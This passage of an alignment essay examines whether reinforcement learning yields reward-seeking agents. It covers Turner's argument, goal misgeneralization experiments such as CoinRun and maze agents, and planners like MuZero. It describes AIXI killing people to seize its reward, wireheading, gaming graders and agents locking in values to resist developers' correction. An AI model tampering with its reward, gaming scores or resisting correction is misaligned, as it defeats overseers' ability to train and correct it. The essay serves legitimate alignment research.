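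Byrnes (2021) had reached a similar conclusion about planning agents a year earlier. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares such an agent to a person with desires and a small demon that edits them. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, the demon changes the desirability of whatever the agent has in mind at that moment. Sometimes this may be the reward signal, but food and friendship also get credit. Byrnes therefore expects the agent to have a weak drive for reward, preferring more of it when other things are equal, but does not expect reward to become its only desire.

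The order of learning also matters. A child learns to want candy because candy predicts a reward. When the child later learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward, candy already predicts it, so the demon does nothing and the child still wants candy. REINFORCE with a baseline similarly stops changing the weights once the agent reliably gets its reward, so the network keeps whatever motives it has by then.

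#### The verdict on AIXI

Turner agrees that AIXI would kill people and take control of its reward, unless its reward was something like a constant. That claim is slightly stronger than the mathematics supports, since AIXI's behaviour also depends on its prior. Turner's more important claim is that AIXI's behaviour has no practical relevance to alignment. AIXI maximizes reward explicitly, and as far as Turner knows, no real system converges to AIXI or AIXItl through reinforcement learning.

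The update rule supports this for the kind of training it describes. Perfect training would give the trash robot the policy that earns the most reward from sorting trash. But with fixed weights and no reward input, the robot would not become AIXI however long it trained. The argument is weaker for a network that receives its past rewards as input and trains on a very wide range of tasks, because such a network would have to use reward as information to do well.

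### Convergence theorems

Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. A defender of the reward-maximizer picture could argue that enough training must therefore lead an agent to the button, but Turner replies that the same reasoning would turn everyone into a drug addict. Value iteration, one of the algorithms these theorems cover, keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each situation and updates each entry using the values of neighbouring situations. If cocaine on the other side of the world is rewarding enough, its value eventually spreads to the agent's current situation, and the agent sets off to get it. Real learners can avoid this outcome if they never try the drug.

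The theorems for policy gradients have demanding conditions. Cen and Chi report that the method always reaches the best policy in a simplified setting with a finite number of situations, a separate score for every action in each situation, and exactly calculated gradients. Even there, it can take longer than exponential time, and progress is especially slow when the best action has a probability close to zero. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the gap to the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, but the bound contains a constant that can allow extremely long training. The proof also assumes "sufficient exploration", which means that training starts from every situation at least some of the time, so the trash robot would have to begin some episodes at the button. The guarantee can fail when actions share weights, as they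 do in a network. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) constructs an example of this failure with only one situation.

Exploring everything would also be dangerous. The clearest proof, from AIXI's own research tradition, is in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), which considers agents guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in any computable environment. Such an agent must keep trying everything. The paper proves that if the agent cannot get nearly maximal reward forever, it will almost certainly either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. For an agent in the real world, losing that ability would mean losing much of its power to act. This supports Turner's remark that an AI that tried every action would quickly kill itself.

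Training can also move away from the best behaviour after finding it. Huang and colleagues constructed a task in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six on average. As REINFORCE trains the model, its average reward rises steadily while the probability of the best answer falls almost to zero. Progress then stalls for an exponentially long time, even with exact gradients. They also proved that a modified method avoids this problem by keeping the policy close to a reference model and regularly replacing that reference with the latest policy. Turner's argument therefore depends partly on the algorithms in use, and better ones may find more of the available reward.

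Incomplete exploration can keep an agent from discovering ways to exploit its reward only if those ways rarely come up in training. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this point in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. Unless the grader is perfect, the behavior that earns reward will sometimes differ from the intended behavior during ordinary training, so an agent can benefit from paying attention to reward without finding a hidden button. If a robot is rewarded when a camera shows a clean floor, for example, it may accidentally push trash under a rug within its first hundred attempts. This answers Turner's argument from exploration, but it does not show that the robot would come to want reward, since it might just learn to push trash under rugs.

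### Selection and the analogy with evolution

Christiano also commented that he expected gradient descent to favour policies that choose actions by their expected reward. Turner had anticipated this argument and answered that the same reasoning would give the wrong conclusion about evolution. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives), but it produced people who want food, friends and children, and hardly anyone who tries to maximize genetic fitness. So the fact that training selects for something does not imply that the trained network aims at it.

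Christiano agreed that the selection argument is not a theorem, and one counterexample is enough to show that. But he disputed how much evolution shows about what is likely. People do have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren, and he expects that further selection would strengthen it. He thinks that one policy scoring better than another is a good initial reason to expect training to find the better one, and that anyone who expects otherwise should say what would prevent it.

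The analogy has another weakness. For nearly all of human evolution, nobody had the concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour people who reasoned about how to maximize it. Evolution is therefore a good guide to agents that cannot represent what their training selects for, but a poorer guide to a language model whose training text discusses reward.

Turner's other answer is that training selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal. A network must distinguish exits from walls to solve a maze, but it does not have to represent the memory location that stores its reward.

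This reply works only when reward and the goal match exactly. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that an AI that learns from human feedback can almost always get slightly more reward by predicting what people will reward. Byrnes answered that this advantage need not decide the outcome, because other features of training, such as penalties that favour simpler networks, may have the opposite effect. They therefore disagree about the relative size of these effects, which can't be worked out from the update rule alone.

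#### What human learning suggests

Learning within a person's lifetime may be a closer comparison to network training than evolution is, since the brain also learns from reward signals. Turner thinks that people mostly come to value things like dogs and friendship and that pleasure is a weaker motive, and he expects reward to be a secondary motive in AI as well. Christiano objected that human brains do much besides reinforcement learning, so human motives are weak evidence about what reinforcement learning produces.

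In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. This makes the human case less favourable to his argument, because it is nearly the choice that defines a reward optimizer. Turner doubts that pleasure is the same thing as the brain's learning signal, which may save the distinction between people and reward optimizers, but the example shows that a learned interest in reward can decide some choices without being a person's main motive.

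### Protecting existing goals

Turner also argues that an intelligent agent with other goals would avoid wireheading to protect them. Suppose the trash robot understands its own training. It can predict that pressing the button would reinforce pressing and make it care less about trash. Less trash would then end up in the bin, so it leaves the button alone. People refuse addictive drugs for similar reasons. This strategy would work in REINFORCE because the algorithm learns only from actions the agent takes, so an agent that never presses the button never gets an update for pressing it.

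The argument assumes that the agent acquires a different goal and understands training before training makes it want reward. But early in training, a simple agent may press the button by accident and change without having predicted that it would. The argument also assumes that the agent can avoid the rewards that would change it. A robot can stay away from a button, but an agent cannot easily avoid a grader that scores every attempt and often makes small mistakes.

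Turner illustrated the idea with an agent that has learned to collect raspberries for a reward of 1 and comes to a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. The agent might stay out of the maze so that it keeps preferring raspberries. Jacob Cannell, another commenter, replied that an agent able to predict such an update could also predict the reward, and that existing planning systems would go for the blueberry.

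The account of deception in "Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests that the raspberry-lover would also collect the blueberry to keep training from changing its goal. Eating the blueberry protects that goal if the update strengthens the agent's whole policy, including a plan to get raspberries in the long run. The agent should stay away if the update instead strengthens a liking for blueberries, because that would erode the goal.

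Neither outcome makes the agent safe. Byrnes was glad that agents might permanently avoid wireheading, but worried that they might lock in their values before those values matched what the programmers intended. An agent that avoids the reward button to preserve its goals may also resist its developers' attempts to correct them.

### The researchers who want reward

One reply to Turner points out that researchers who develop reinforcement learning do try to maximize reward themselves, by looking for algorithms that score highly on many kinds of task with little data and computing power. The reply accepts a narrower version of Turner's claim, that a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily act to maximize reward when it is run. But it suggests that policies from the most powerful training methods will look more like maximizers than the policies in small academic experiments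 do.

Choosing among training runs adds a real pressure that the update rule leaves out. If developers run a hundred versions of training and keep the one with the highest score, they can select for properties that no single run would have strengthened. But because they select by score, they still can't tell robots that want trash in the bin from robots that want reward unless the two kinds score differently.

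The same reply describes a captive whom alien scientists train to predict text in their language. After each mistake, they operate on the captive's brain to make the right answer more likely. The captive notices that the instructor has left the answers in view, and copies them to avoid more surgery. The captive has a strong reason to get a high score but doesn't value it for its own sake. Turner's claim is about agents that value reward primarily for itself, so the captive isn't a counterexample. But a trainer who looked only at scores would be misled just as badly.

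### What Turner withdrew

In a 2022 essay, Turner considered why an agent wouldn't think about reward early in training and have that thought reinforced. Turner responded by asking why an agent that collects trash in a blue room wouldn't think about making the walls blue. Turner assumed that an untrained agent had no more reason to think about reward than about blue walls. In Turner's view, the agent would already have other motives by the time it understood reward. Turner acknowledged that starting with a pretrained language model would change the agent's initial computations in ways the essay had not yet analysed.

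In 2025 Turner withdrew this argument. Turner had been picturing a robot that starts with no knowledge and learns from a person pressing a button, and had not understood how much a language model would already know. Language models learn about reward from their pretraining text, so thoughts about reward can occur in their first attempts during reinforcement learning, and training can reinforce those thoughts from the start.

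Suppose 1 in every 100 of a model's attempts contains thoughts about what the grader wants. Such thoughts will appear in about 100 of 10,000 attempts, whereas the robot had only a 1 per cent chance of pressing its button even once. Lack of exploration therefore no longer prevents the update from acting on them. With a baseline, these thoughts will become more common on average if the attempts that contain them score better than the others.

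Turner gave two other reasons why he thought reward optimization was more likely than he had in 2022. Training data contains many descriptions of smart AIs that pursue reward, and a model that comes to see itself as a smart AI may imitate them. Developers could also produce a reward optimizer deliberately, perhaps just by telling a model to prioritize reward.

Turner still holds that reward is not by definition a trained system's goal and that realistic reward functions do not represent goals. Turner also predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer without instructions or examples that encourage it. To refute this prediction, a trained system would have to interfere with the reward signal itself. Across varied tasks, it would also have to choose more reward over doing the task in over 70 per cent of cases where it could not have both.

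## What small trained agents learned to pursue

Several goals can fit the same reward. To find out which one an agent has learned, researchers train it where two possible goals lead to the same behaviour, then test it where they lead to different behaviour. They have done this since 2021 with small agents that play simple games. In the tests, the agents often kept their skills but pursued something other than what had earned them reward.

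### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and lava to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward and is normally at the far right end. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels. They then moved the coin to random places and tested the agent without further training. It still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

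The 2022 version of the paper uses Rohin Shah's term for this kind of failure, goal misgeneralization. In new conditions, the agent still acts capably but gets little reward because it appears to pursue a different objective. In specification gaming, by contrast, an agent scores well in a way the designers did not intend. The reward function in CoinRun matched exactly what the designers wanted, but the agent scored badly on it.

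Counting collected coins can hide the failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different scoring method in *CoinRun* (2023), and their agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels. But a crude program that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50 per cent. Most of the coins were on the way, and the agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping there, with the coin visible behind it.

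Slightly more varied training made the failure much less common. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels. One reader estimated from their graph that even 2 per cent cut the failure to about a third of its original frequency. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere in it.

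#### What the agent was following

The training method, PPO, used a network with two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic whose predictions of future reward help to calculate the training updates. Koch and colleagues found that the critic predicted much more reward near the end of a level, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore also learned to associate reward with the end of the level instead of the coin, but the actor's choices did not follow the critic's predictions. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The agent still continued to the right in all 114 cases, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "reach the wall".

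In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which improved its performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made mistakes. Further tests suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin at all. If the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent can reach it by moving right, without recognizing it.

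It is debatable whether a tendency to move right counts as a goal. Koch and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when that helps predict its behaviour, without assuming that the system represents the goal internally. Their 2022 version adds a formal test that Laurent Orseau, who co-wrote the delusion box paper, had developed with Legg and another colleague. The test compares how likely a path is for an agent seeking some location and for a simple device that reacts to the square in front of it. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent to a path that led efficiently to the wrong place, and 0.07 to one that mostly wandered at random. The researchers constructed these paths, so the result supports the distinction between agents and devices but does not show that the CoinRun agent had a goal.

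### Corners, colours and keys

Koch and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In both games, the agent could succeed in training by going to a fixed place or in a fixed direction, without recognizing the object that earned the reward.

Another maze experiment removed this shortcut by placing a yellow object at random. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow object of a different shape and an object of the original shape in a different colour. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, it almost always went to the yellow one. Nothing in training had favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learned.

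A follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), tested many agents, each trained from different random starting weights, on the same 1,000 new levels. In its simplified maze, an agent that moved at random usually reached one of the objects before time ran out, but took 96 steps on average, compared with 4 for a trained agent. Because reaching an object is weak evidence that an agent was seeking it, the study measured each agent's competence as well as its preference.

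In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In a test level with ten keys and five chests, five keys would be useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Because keys were scarce in training, every key was worth collecting, so training never penalized the agent for treating keys as valuable in themselves.

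Language models can show a related tendency. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a model moving around a grid always fetched a key when a locked door blocked its way, but useless keys also influenced its behaviour. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

### Inside a maze-solving network

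Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, examined one of the maze agents more closely in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner.

The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close. Straight-line distance seemed to matter even after accounting for the number of steps, whereas an agent that sought cheese efficiently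 would consider only the steps.

#### Finding and editing the cheese features

The network processes an image in layers, each of which produces grids of numbers called channels. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers in all. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and found 11 channels whose high values moved with it.

To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze. This changed the network's preferred action at the point of choice in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, although the 11 per cent suggests that they carry some other information too.

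Changing one of the 32,768 numbers often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze, even when the cheese was somewhere else. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still. Other parts of the network must therefore also have tracked the cheese's location.

In another experiment, researchers recorded the network's internal activations in a maze with and without cheese. Subtracting the difference while the network ran made it much less likely to go for the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding a similar difference, calculated from a maze with a path extended further into the corner, made the network more likely to go there. Both adjustments worked when applied together. However, adding the cheese difference did not increase cheese-seeking,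 and subtracting the corner difference did not reduce corner-seeking.

Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had several goals and that the situation determined which one it pursued. A single rule that weighed the distances to the cheese and the corner might produce similar choices, so the number of goals depends partly on how one describes the network. But the results contradict the expectation that a network rewarded for reaching cheese would learn to seek cheese wherever it was.

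### How much variety is enough

The 2 per cent that worked well in CoinRun is too little in some games and more than enough in another. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used new versions of the cheese and keys games to vary the share of training levels in which the intended goal and its substitute called for different behaviour. In the corner and keys games, agents kept pursuing the substitute until this share reached about 10 per cent. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough.

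Levels that distinguish the two goals have little effect on training when they are rare, because an agent with the wrong goal loses little reward. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 per cent of the available reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training can fall short of the best possible average reward by at least that much, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. This also limits the selection argument, because training need not find a policy that earns slightly more reward.

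Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent earns there. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more of those levels. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible reward exactly, worked at every nonzero share of such levels they tested, down to 1 in 100,000. When the method estimated that reward instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys game. The remedy also assumes that developers can produce levels that reveal the wrong goal and reward the agent correctly in them.

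### Goals that form in stages

Recent work suggests that heading for the corner can be a stage in learning to seek cheese. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent with the cheese in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Next it headed for the corner region, passing through the cheese if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese. At each change, its regret fell sharply and a mathematical measure of its complexity rose. This matched a theoretical prediction that training proceeds from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. If the cheese never leaves the corner, going to the corner already earns full reward, so learning to seek the cheese would earn the agent nothing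 more.

In a second paper, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) found that the network continued to reorganize and become simpler even when its policy was almost fixed. Watching the agent's behaviour would not reveal these changes.

The order of training matters too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek either one coloured shape or first one and then another. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, to see whether its choices fitted a single scale of preference. On such a scale, an agent that picks a cross over a ring 73 per cent of the time, and the ring over a diamond equally often, should pick the cross over the diamond about 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to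 three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the object chosen more often in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs.

The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences even in situations where training had given them no reason to have any. Shape usually influenced them more than colour, but Koch and colleagues had found the opposite in their maze, so neither preference is general. Agents often still favoured features of their first goal after training on a second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new feature, so reversing the order of the goals could change its final preferences. Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences with a simple model that used the agent's training history, but could not have done so from the last reward function alone.

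### Two readings of the evidence

These experiments are evidence against inferring a trained system's goal from its reward function. The agents earned high rewards in training and then pursued a direction, a corner, a colour or a supply of keys. AIXI keeps learning from reward, so in CoinRun it could have reached the wall, received no reward and gone back for the coin.

The CoinRun agent had no way to do this, because its weights were fixed during the test and its only input was a single image of the game, with no reward signal or memory of earlier images. It also had no information about how its reward was calculated. Its failure to pursue reward is therefore weak evidence about systems that can represent that process, such as a language model trained on text about graders. The experiments also never made the agent choose between doing the task for no reward and getting reward without doing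 the task, so they could not identify a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

The critic is a partial exception because it did predict reward, but the actor walked through the wall against that prediction. A network can therefore contain a prediction of reward that does not control its actions. This result may not apply to DQN, which chooses its actions by comparing such predictions, whereas PPO uses the critic only in training.

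The remedy for goal misgeneralization is also limited when a system can represent its grader. Moving the cheese teaches an agent to stop relying on the corner, because going there no longer earns reward. But an agent that aimed at the reward itself would score well wherever the cheese was, so moving the cheese would not train it to stop aiming at reward.

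## Trained systems that plan, and how close they come to AIXI

The CoinRun agent's network predicted reward, but the agent did not use those predictions to choose its moves. Other systems choose each action by comparing the rewards they predict for different options. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, based the strongest technical objection to Turner's essay on these systems. The objection is that policy gradient methods are only one family of reinforcement learning algorithms, and that a system that searches possible futures for the most reward does optimize reward. Gwern added that people plan and that a superintelligence would too, so an account that treats planning as an exception leaves out the systems that matter most.

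Turner had limited the essay to model-free policy gradients, and agreed that a system optimizes reward if it uses reward itself as its search criterion, as AIXI does. For systems that combine search with a trained network, Turner asks how much of the performance comes from explicit search using a reward criterion. If most of it comes from what the network has learned, Turner does not count the whole system as optimizing reward.

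Another participant in the debate recalled that DQN and DeepMind's Go programs, the most celebrated systems of the mid-2010s, contained a component that looked for the action with the highest learned score. This helps explain why people at the time pictured advanced AI as a reward maximizer. Developers now mostly use policy gradients when they apply reinforcement learning to large language models, but planning systems remain the best place to look for something like AIXI.

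### An agent built from AIXI's equation

Veness, Ng and colleagues, including Hutter and David Silver, built a working agent by replacing the two parts of AIXI's equation that no computer can handle (*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, 2009).

The first part is the sum over all programs, which the agent replaces with a sum over prediction trees. Each tree uses the most recent bits of the history to give the probability that the next bit is 1. A method called context-tree weighting averages the predictions of all trees up to a fixed depth, at most 96 bits in the experiments, and gives simpler trees more weight. Some of the bits encode the reward, so the agent predicts its reward the same way it predicts its observations.

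The second part is the search through every possible future. In the largest test, a version of the video game Pacman, the agent has four moves and each percept takes 24 bits, so one cycle can go in up to 67 million ways and four cycles in about $2 \times 10^{31}$. The agent uses Monte Carlo tree search to sample only 500 futures per move. It simulates them one at a time, using its predictor to generate the percepts, and runs more simulations of the moves that have led to high total rewards so far.

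With enough experience and search, the agent came close to the best possible play in eight small problems, including noughts and crosses against a random opponent and a three-card form of poker. In Pacman it could see only the walls around it and a few clues about food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, because its trees would need far too much experience.

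This agent explicitly maximizes reward, and no trained policy contributes to its choices. Even so, when Veness and colleagues compared its deep tree search with a simpler planner that tries each first move and then simulates random ones, most scores hardly changed. The exception was a game in which the agent sits on a chair facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Listening locates the tiger correctly 85 per cent of the time but works only while the agent is sitting, and the agent has to stand up before it can open a door. Tree search averaged a reward of 3.97 per cycle, and the simpler planner averaged −0.97.

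The agent shares AIXI's objective but not its understanding of the world. Its hypotheses are only patterns in recent bits, so it cannot form the ones that AIXI's takeover depends on. If a random move filled the reward bits with ones, the agent could learn to repeat that move, but it could not infer from the layout of a room that a keyboard controls its reward.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero searches with a perfect simulator of the game's rules (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). It runs 800 simulations for each move. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. A neural network then estimates who will win from there and suggests which replies to look at first. If the game has ended, the simulator supplies the actual result instead. The value of a move is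 the average of these estimates and results over all the simulations that passed through it.

Suppose that wins count as +1 and losses as −1, and that the first four simulations of a move end in positions the network rates at 0.6. The fifth reaches a lost game, which is scored −1 by the rules of the game rather than by the network. The move's average falls from 0.6 to (4 × 0.6 − 1)/5 = 0.28, so a rival move rated at 0.4 now ranks above it.

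Gwern argues that with enough search this would happen everywhere. The tree would grow until every line reached the end of the game, and errors in the network's estimates would no longer affect the result. On this view the network is a cache, a store of earlier results that saves time without changing what is computed. Gwern also points out that such programs take big risks when they are behind, and that when they are ahead they give up pieces or territory to make the win safer, because only winning earns reward, whatever the margin.

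Turner replies that AlphaZero gets most of its strength from the network and played extremely well even without search. Training a network on game results and then searching with its estimates does not mean that the whole system cares about reward. It might instead pursue something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces.

Gwern describes a limit that no actual search comes near. A game of Go can last more than 200 moves, so for most of the game nearly every simulation ends in an estimate by the network. The programs' willingness to sacrifice territory is good evidence that they play to win, but it does not show how much the search contributes, because a network trained to predict the winner would tend to favour the same moves without any search.

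AlphaZero's simulator contains only legal moves, which matters more for the forecasts about AIXI. No sequence of legal moves interferes with the computer that records the result, so even if AlphaZero maximized its reward perfectly, its planning could not include taking control of that reward.

### MuZero

MuZero, the successor, has no simulator and learns its own model of the game. One part of its network turns recent screens or board positions into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third estimates which actions are promising and how much reward will follow in total. The search works much as in AlphaZero, with hidden states in place of positions. It scores a line of $l$ actions as

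$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{l-1} r_l + \gamma^l v$$

where each $r$ is a predicted reward, $v$ is the estimate of everything after the last action, and $\gamma$ is the discount, 0.997 in Atari games. This is close to the sum of rewards in AIXI's equation. If the predicted rewards are 1, 0 and 2 and the final estimate is 10, the line scores 12.9, of which 9.9 comes from the final estimate. MuZero therefore searches explicitly for predicted reward, but much of what it compares can be a learned guess about what lies beyond the search.

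Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much the search contributed. MuZero beat the best earlier model-free system in 42 of 57 Atari games, but once trained, it still played these games well when it followed the network's suggested action with no further search. More simulations helped slightly, up to about 100 per move. In Go, searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training kept improving its play. By Turner's test, the same algorithm is closer to AIXI when it plays Go than when it plays Atari games.

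Search made a larger difference during training. The network learns to suggest the actions that search selected, which in turn improves the next search. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the network on Ms. Pac-Man by Q-learning without search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) also found that, in most of its environments, search was most useful for producing good examples to learn from. Simple, shallow search often did as well as more complex planning. Searching at test time helped only slightly in unfamiliar situations, and only when the model was very accurate.

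The network's behaviour therefore came partly from a search for reward, which supports Gwern's comparison with a cache. But like a cache, a policy copied from a search can become outdated. If a game began to reward different actions, a planner with corrected reward predictions could change its behaviour at once, while the copied policy would keep choosing the old actions.

After training, MuZero would have trouble correcting its predictions if a game stopped giving rewards. Its input in Atari games is the last 32 screens and actions, without the rewards. With its weights fixed, it would keep planning for the rewards its model had learned to predict. AIXI would detect the change because every percept it receives includes a reward.

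### Errors in a learned reward model

A planner that relies on predicted reward can go wrong by exploiting errors in those predictions, which is different from seizing the reward signal. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) sketches a system that lists possible plans, predicts where each one leads, scores the results and carries out the best plan. According to *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, if the scoring is imperfect, the planner in effect becomes an adversary of its own reward model. Its search for high scores can lead it to unfamiliar situations where the model wrongly predicts high reward.

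A simple form of search used with language models shows how this works. The model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Suppose that one answer in 100 has a flaw that makes the reward model mistakenly give it the top score. If the model writes one answer, the user has a 1 per cent chance of seeing the flaw. With 16 answers, the chance rises to $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15 per cent, because the user sees the flaw whenever at least one answer contains it. With 100 answers it is 63 per cent. Selection alone exploits the error, without any change to the language model or any information about the scoring reaching it.

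Extra search did less damage in Atari games, where MuZero's scores fell only slightly when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it more than 100 simulations per move. They suspected that search helped less in Atari than in Go because the model was inaccurate.

To plan to control the physical reward signal, a planner needs a model in which reward depends on some channel, such as a cable or a file, and in which its own actions can affect that channel. MuZero's training does not require such a model. Its hidden state only has to predict rewards, values and good actions, and does not have to match the real state of the world.

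Further training can also correct a planner misled by its own reward model, because the planner receives a low reward after predicting a high one, and the next update can fix the prediction. If a planner takes control of its reward channel instead, it receives the high reward it predicted, and the update confirms the plan. AIXI avoids the first problem in the long run because evidence removes its false hypotheses, but better evidence only makes it more certain that controlling the channel works.

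### Planning that no one programmed

Veness and colleagues, like AlphaZero's and MuZero's designers, wrote the search procedure themselves. Model-free training can also produce a network that plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Planning is valuable because a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has no built-in model of the game, but its layers process the board three times before each move.

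Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning if it formed possible sequences of actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and used them to choose its moves. They trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity at each square to predict which direction the agent would next push a box off that square. These classifiers did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed a plan, usually a set of routes from boxes to targets.

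The network planned by extending several routes at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. It sometimes replaced an obvious route with a longer one when the first was blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, its plans became more accurate.

To test whether the plans controlled behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then edited the network's activity to represent the short route as unused and the long one as the route to take. Edits to the last layer made the agent walk the long route in 98.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 27.8 per cent for random edits of similar size. Similar edits made it push a box along a longer route in 80.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 4.1 per cent for random edits.

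This result weakens any argument that a policy trained by a model-free method cannot search, but it does not show that the search is for reward. The plans consist of moves and pushes that bring boxes to targets, and an agent that wanted the puzzles solved would make the same plans as one that wanted reward. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in another game and in a different type of network, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

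The systems differ in what they search, how they score what they find, and whether they could detect a change in their reward while acting.

| System | What it searches | How it scores a plan | Receives rewards as input while acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent of Veness and colleagues | Sampled futures from a learned predictor | Total predicted reward | Yes |
| AlphaZero | Legal continuations of the game | The result if the game ends, otherwise the network's estimate | No |
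| MuZero | Continuations in its learned model | Predicted rewards plus an estimate of the rest | No |
| The Sokoban network of Bush and colleagues | Routes for the boxes and the agent | Unknown | No |

### Networks that learn from their rewards

Gwern's second argument concerns trained networks that also receive their past rewards as input. Suppose a network chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. One pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and occasionally they swap odds. A network without memory, trained while the left machine is better, will keep choosing left after the swap if its weights are fixed. A network that has a memory and receives a record of its past choices and rewards can learn to switch machines after a run of failures, if it is trained by the same policy gradient method through many swaps. Once trained, it can switch without any change to its weights.

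Probability theory gives the best moment to change machines. Suppose the odds that the machines have just swapped are 1 to 999. A failure is four times as likely if they have swapped, so each one multiplies the odds by 4. After four failures the odds are 256 to 999, and after five they are 1,024 to 999. The network should change machines after the fifth failure, provided no further swap occurs in the meantime.

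Gwern concludes that REINFORCE, which only scales updates, can produce an inner algorithm that optimizes reward. The example shows that a network could pursue reward even though its training algorithm merely reinforces past actions. But this network's aim remains uncertain, because the game has no task apart from collecting payouts. Gwern also points out that a simple rule for switching after enough failures could replace the learned model once someone found it. The rule would earn the same reward without predicting anything.

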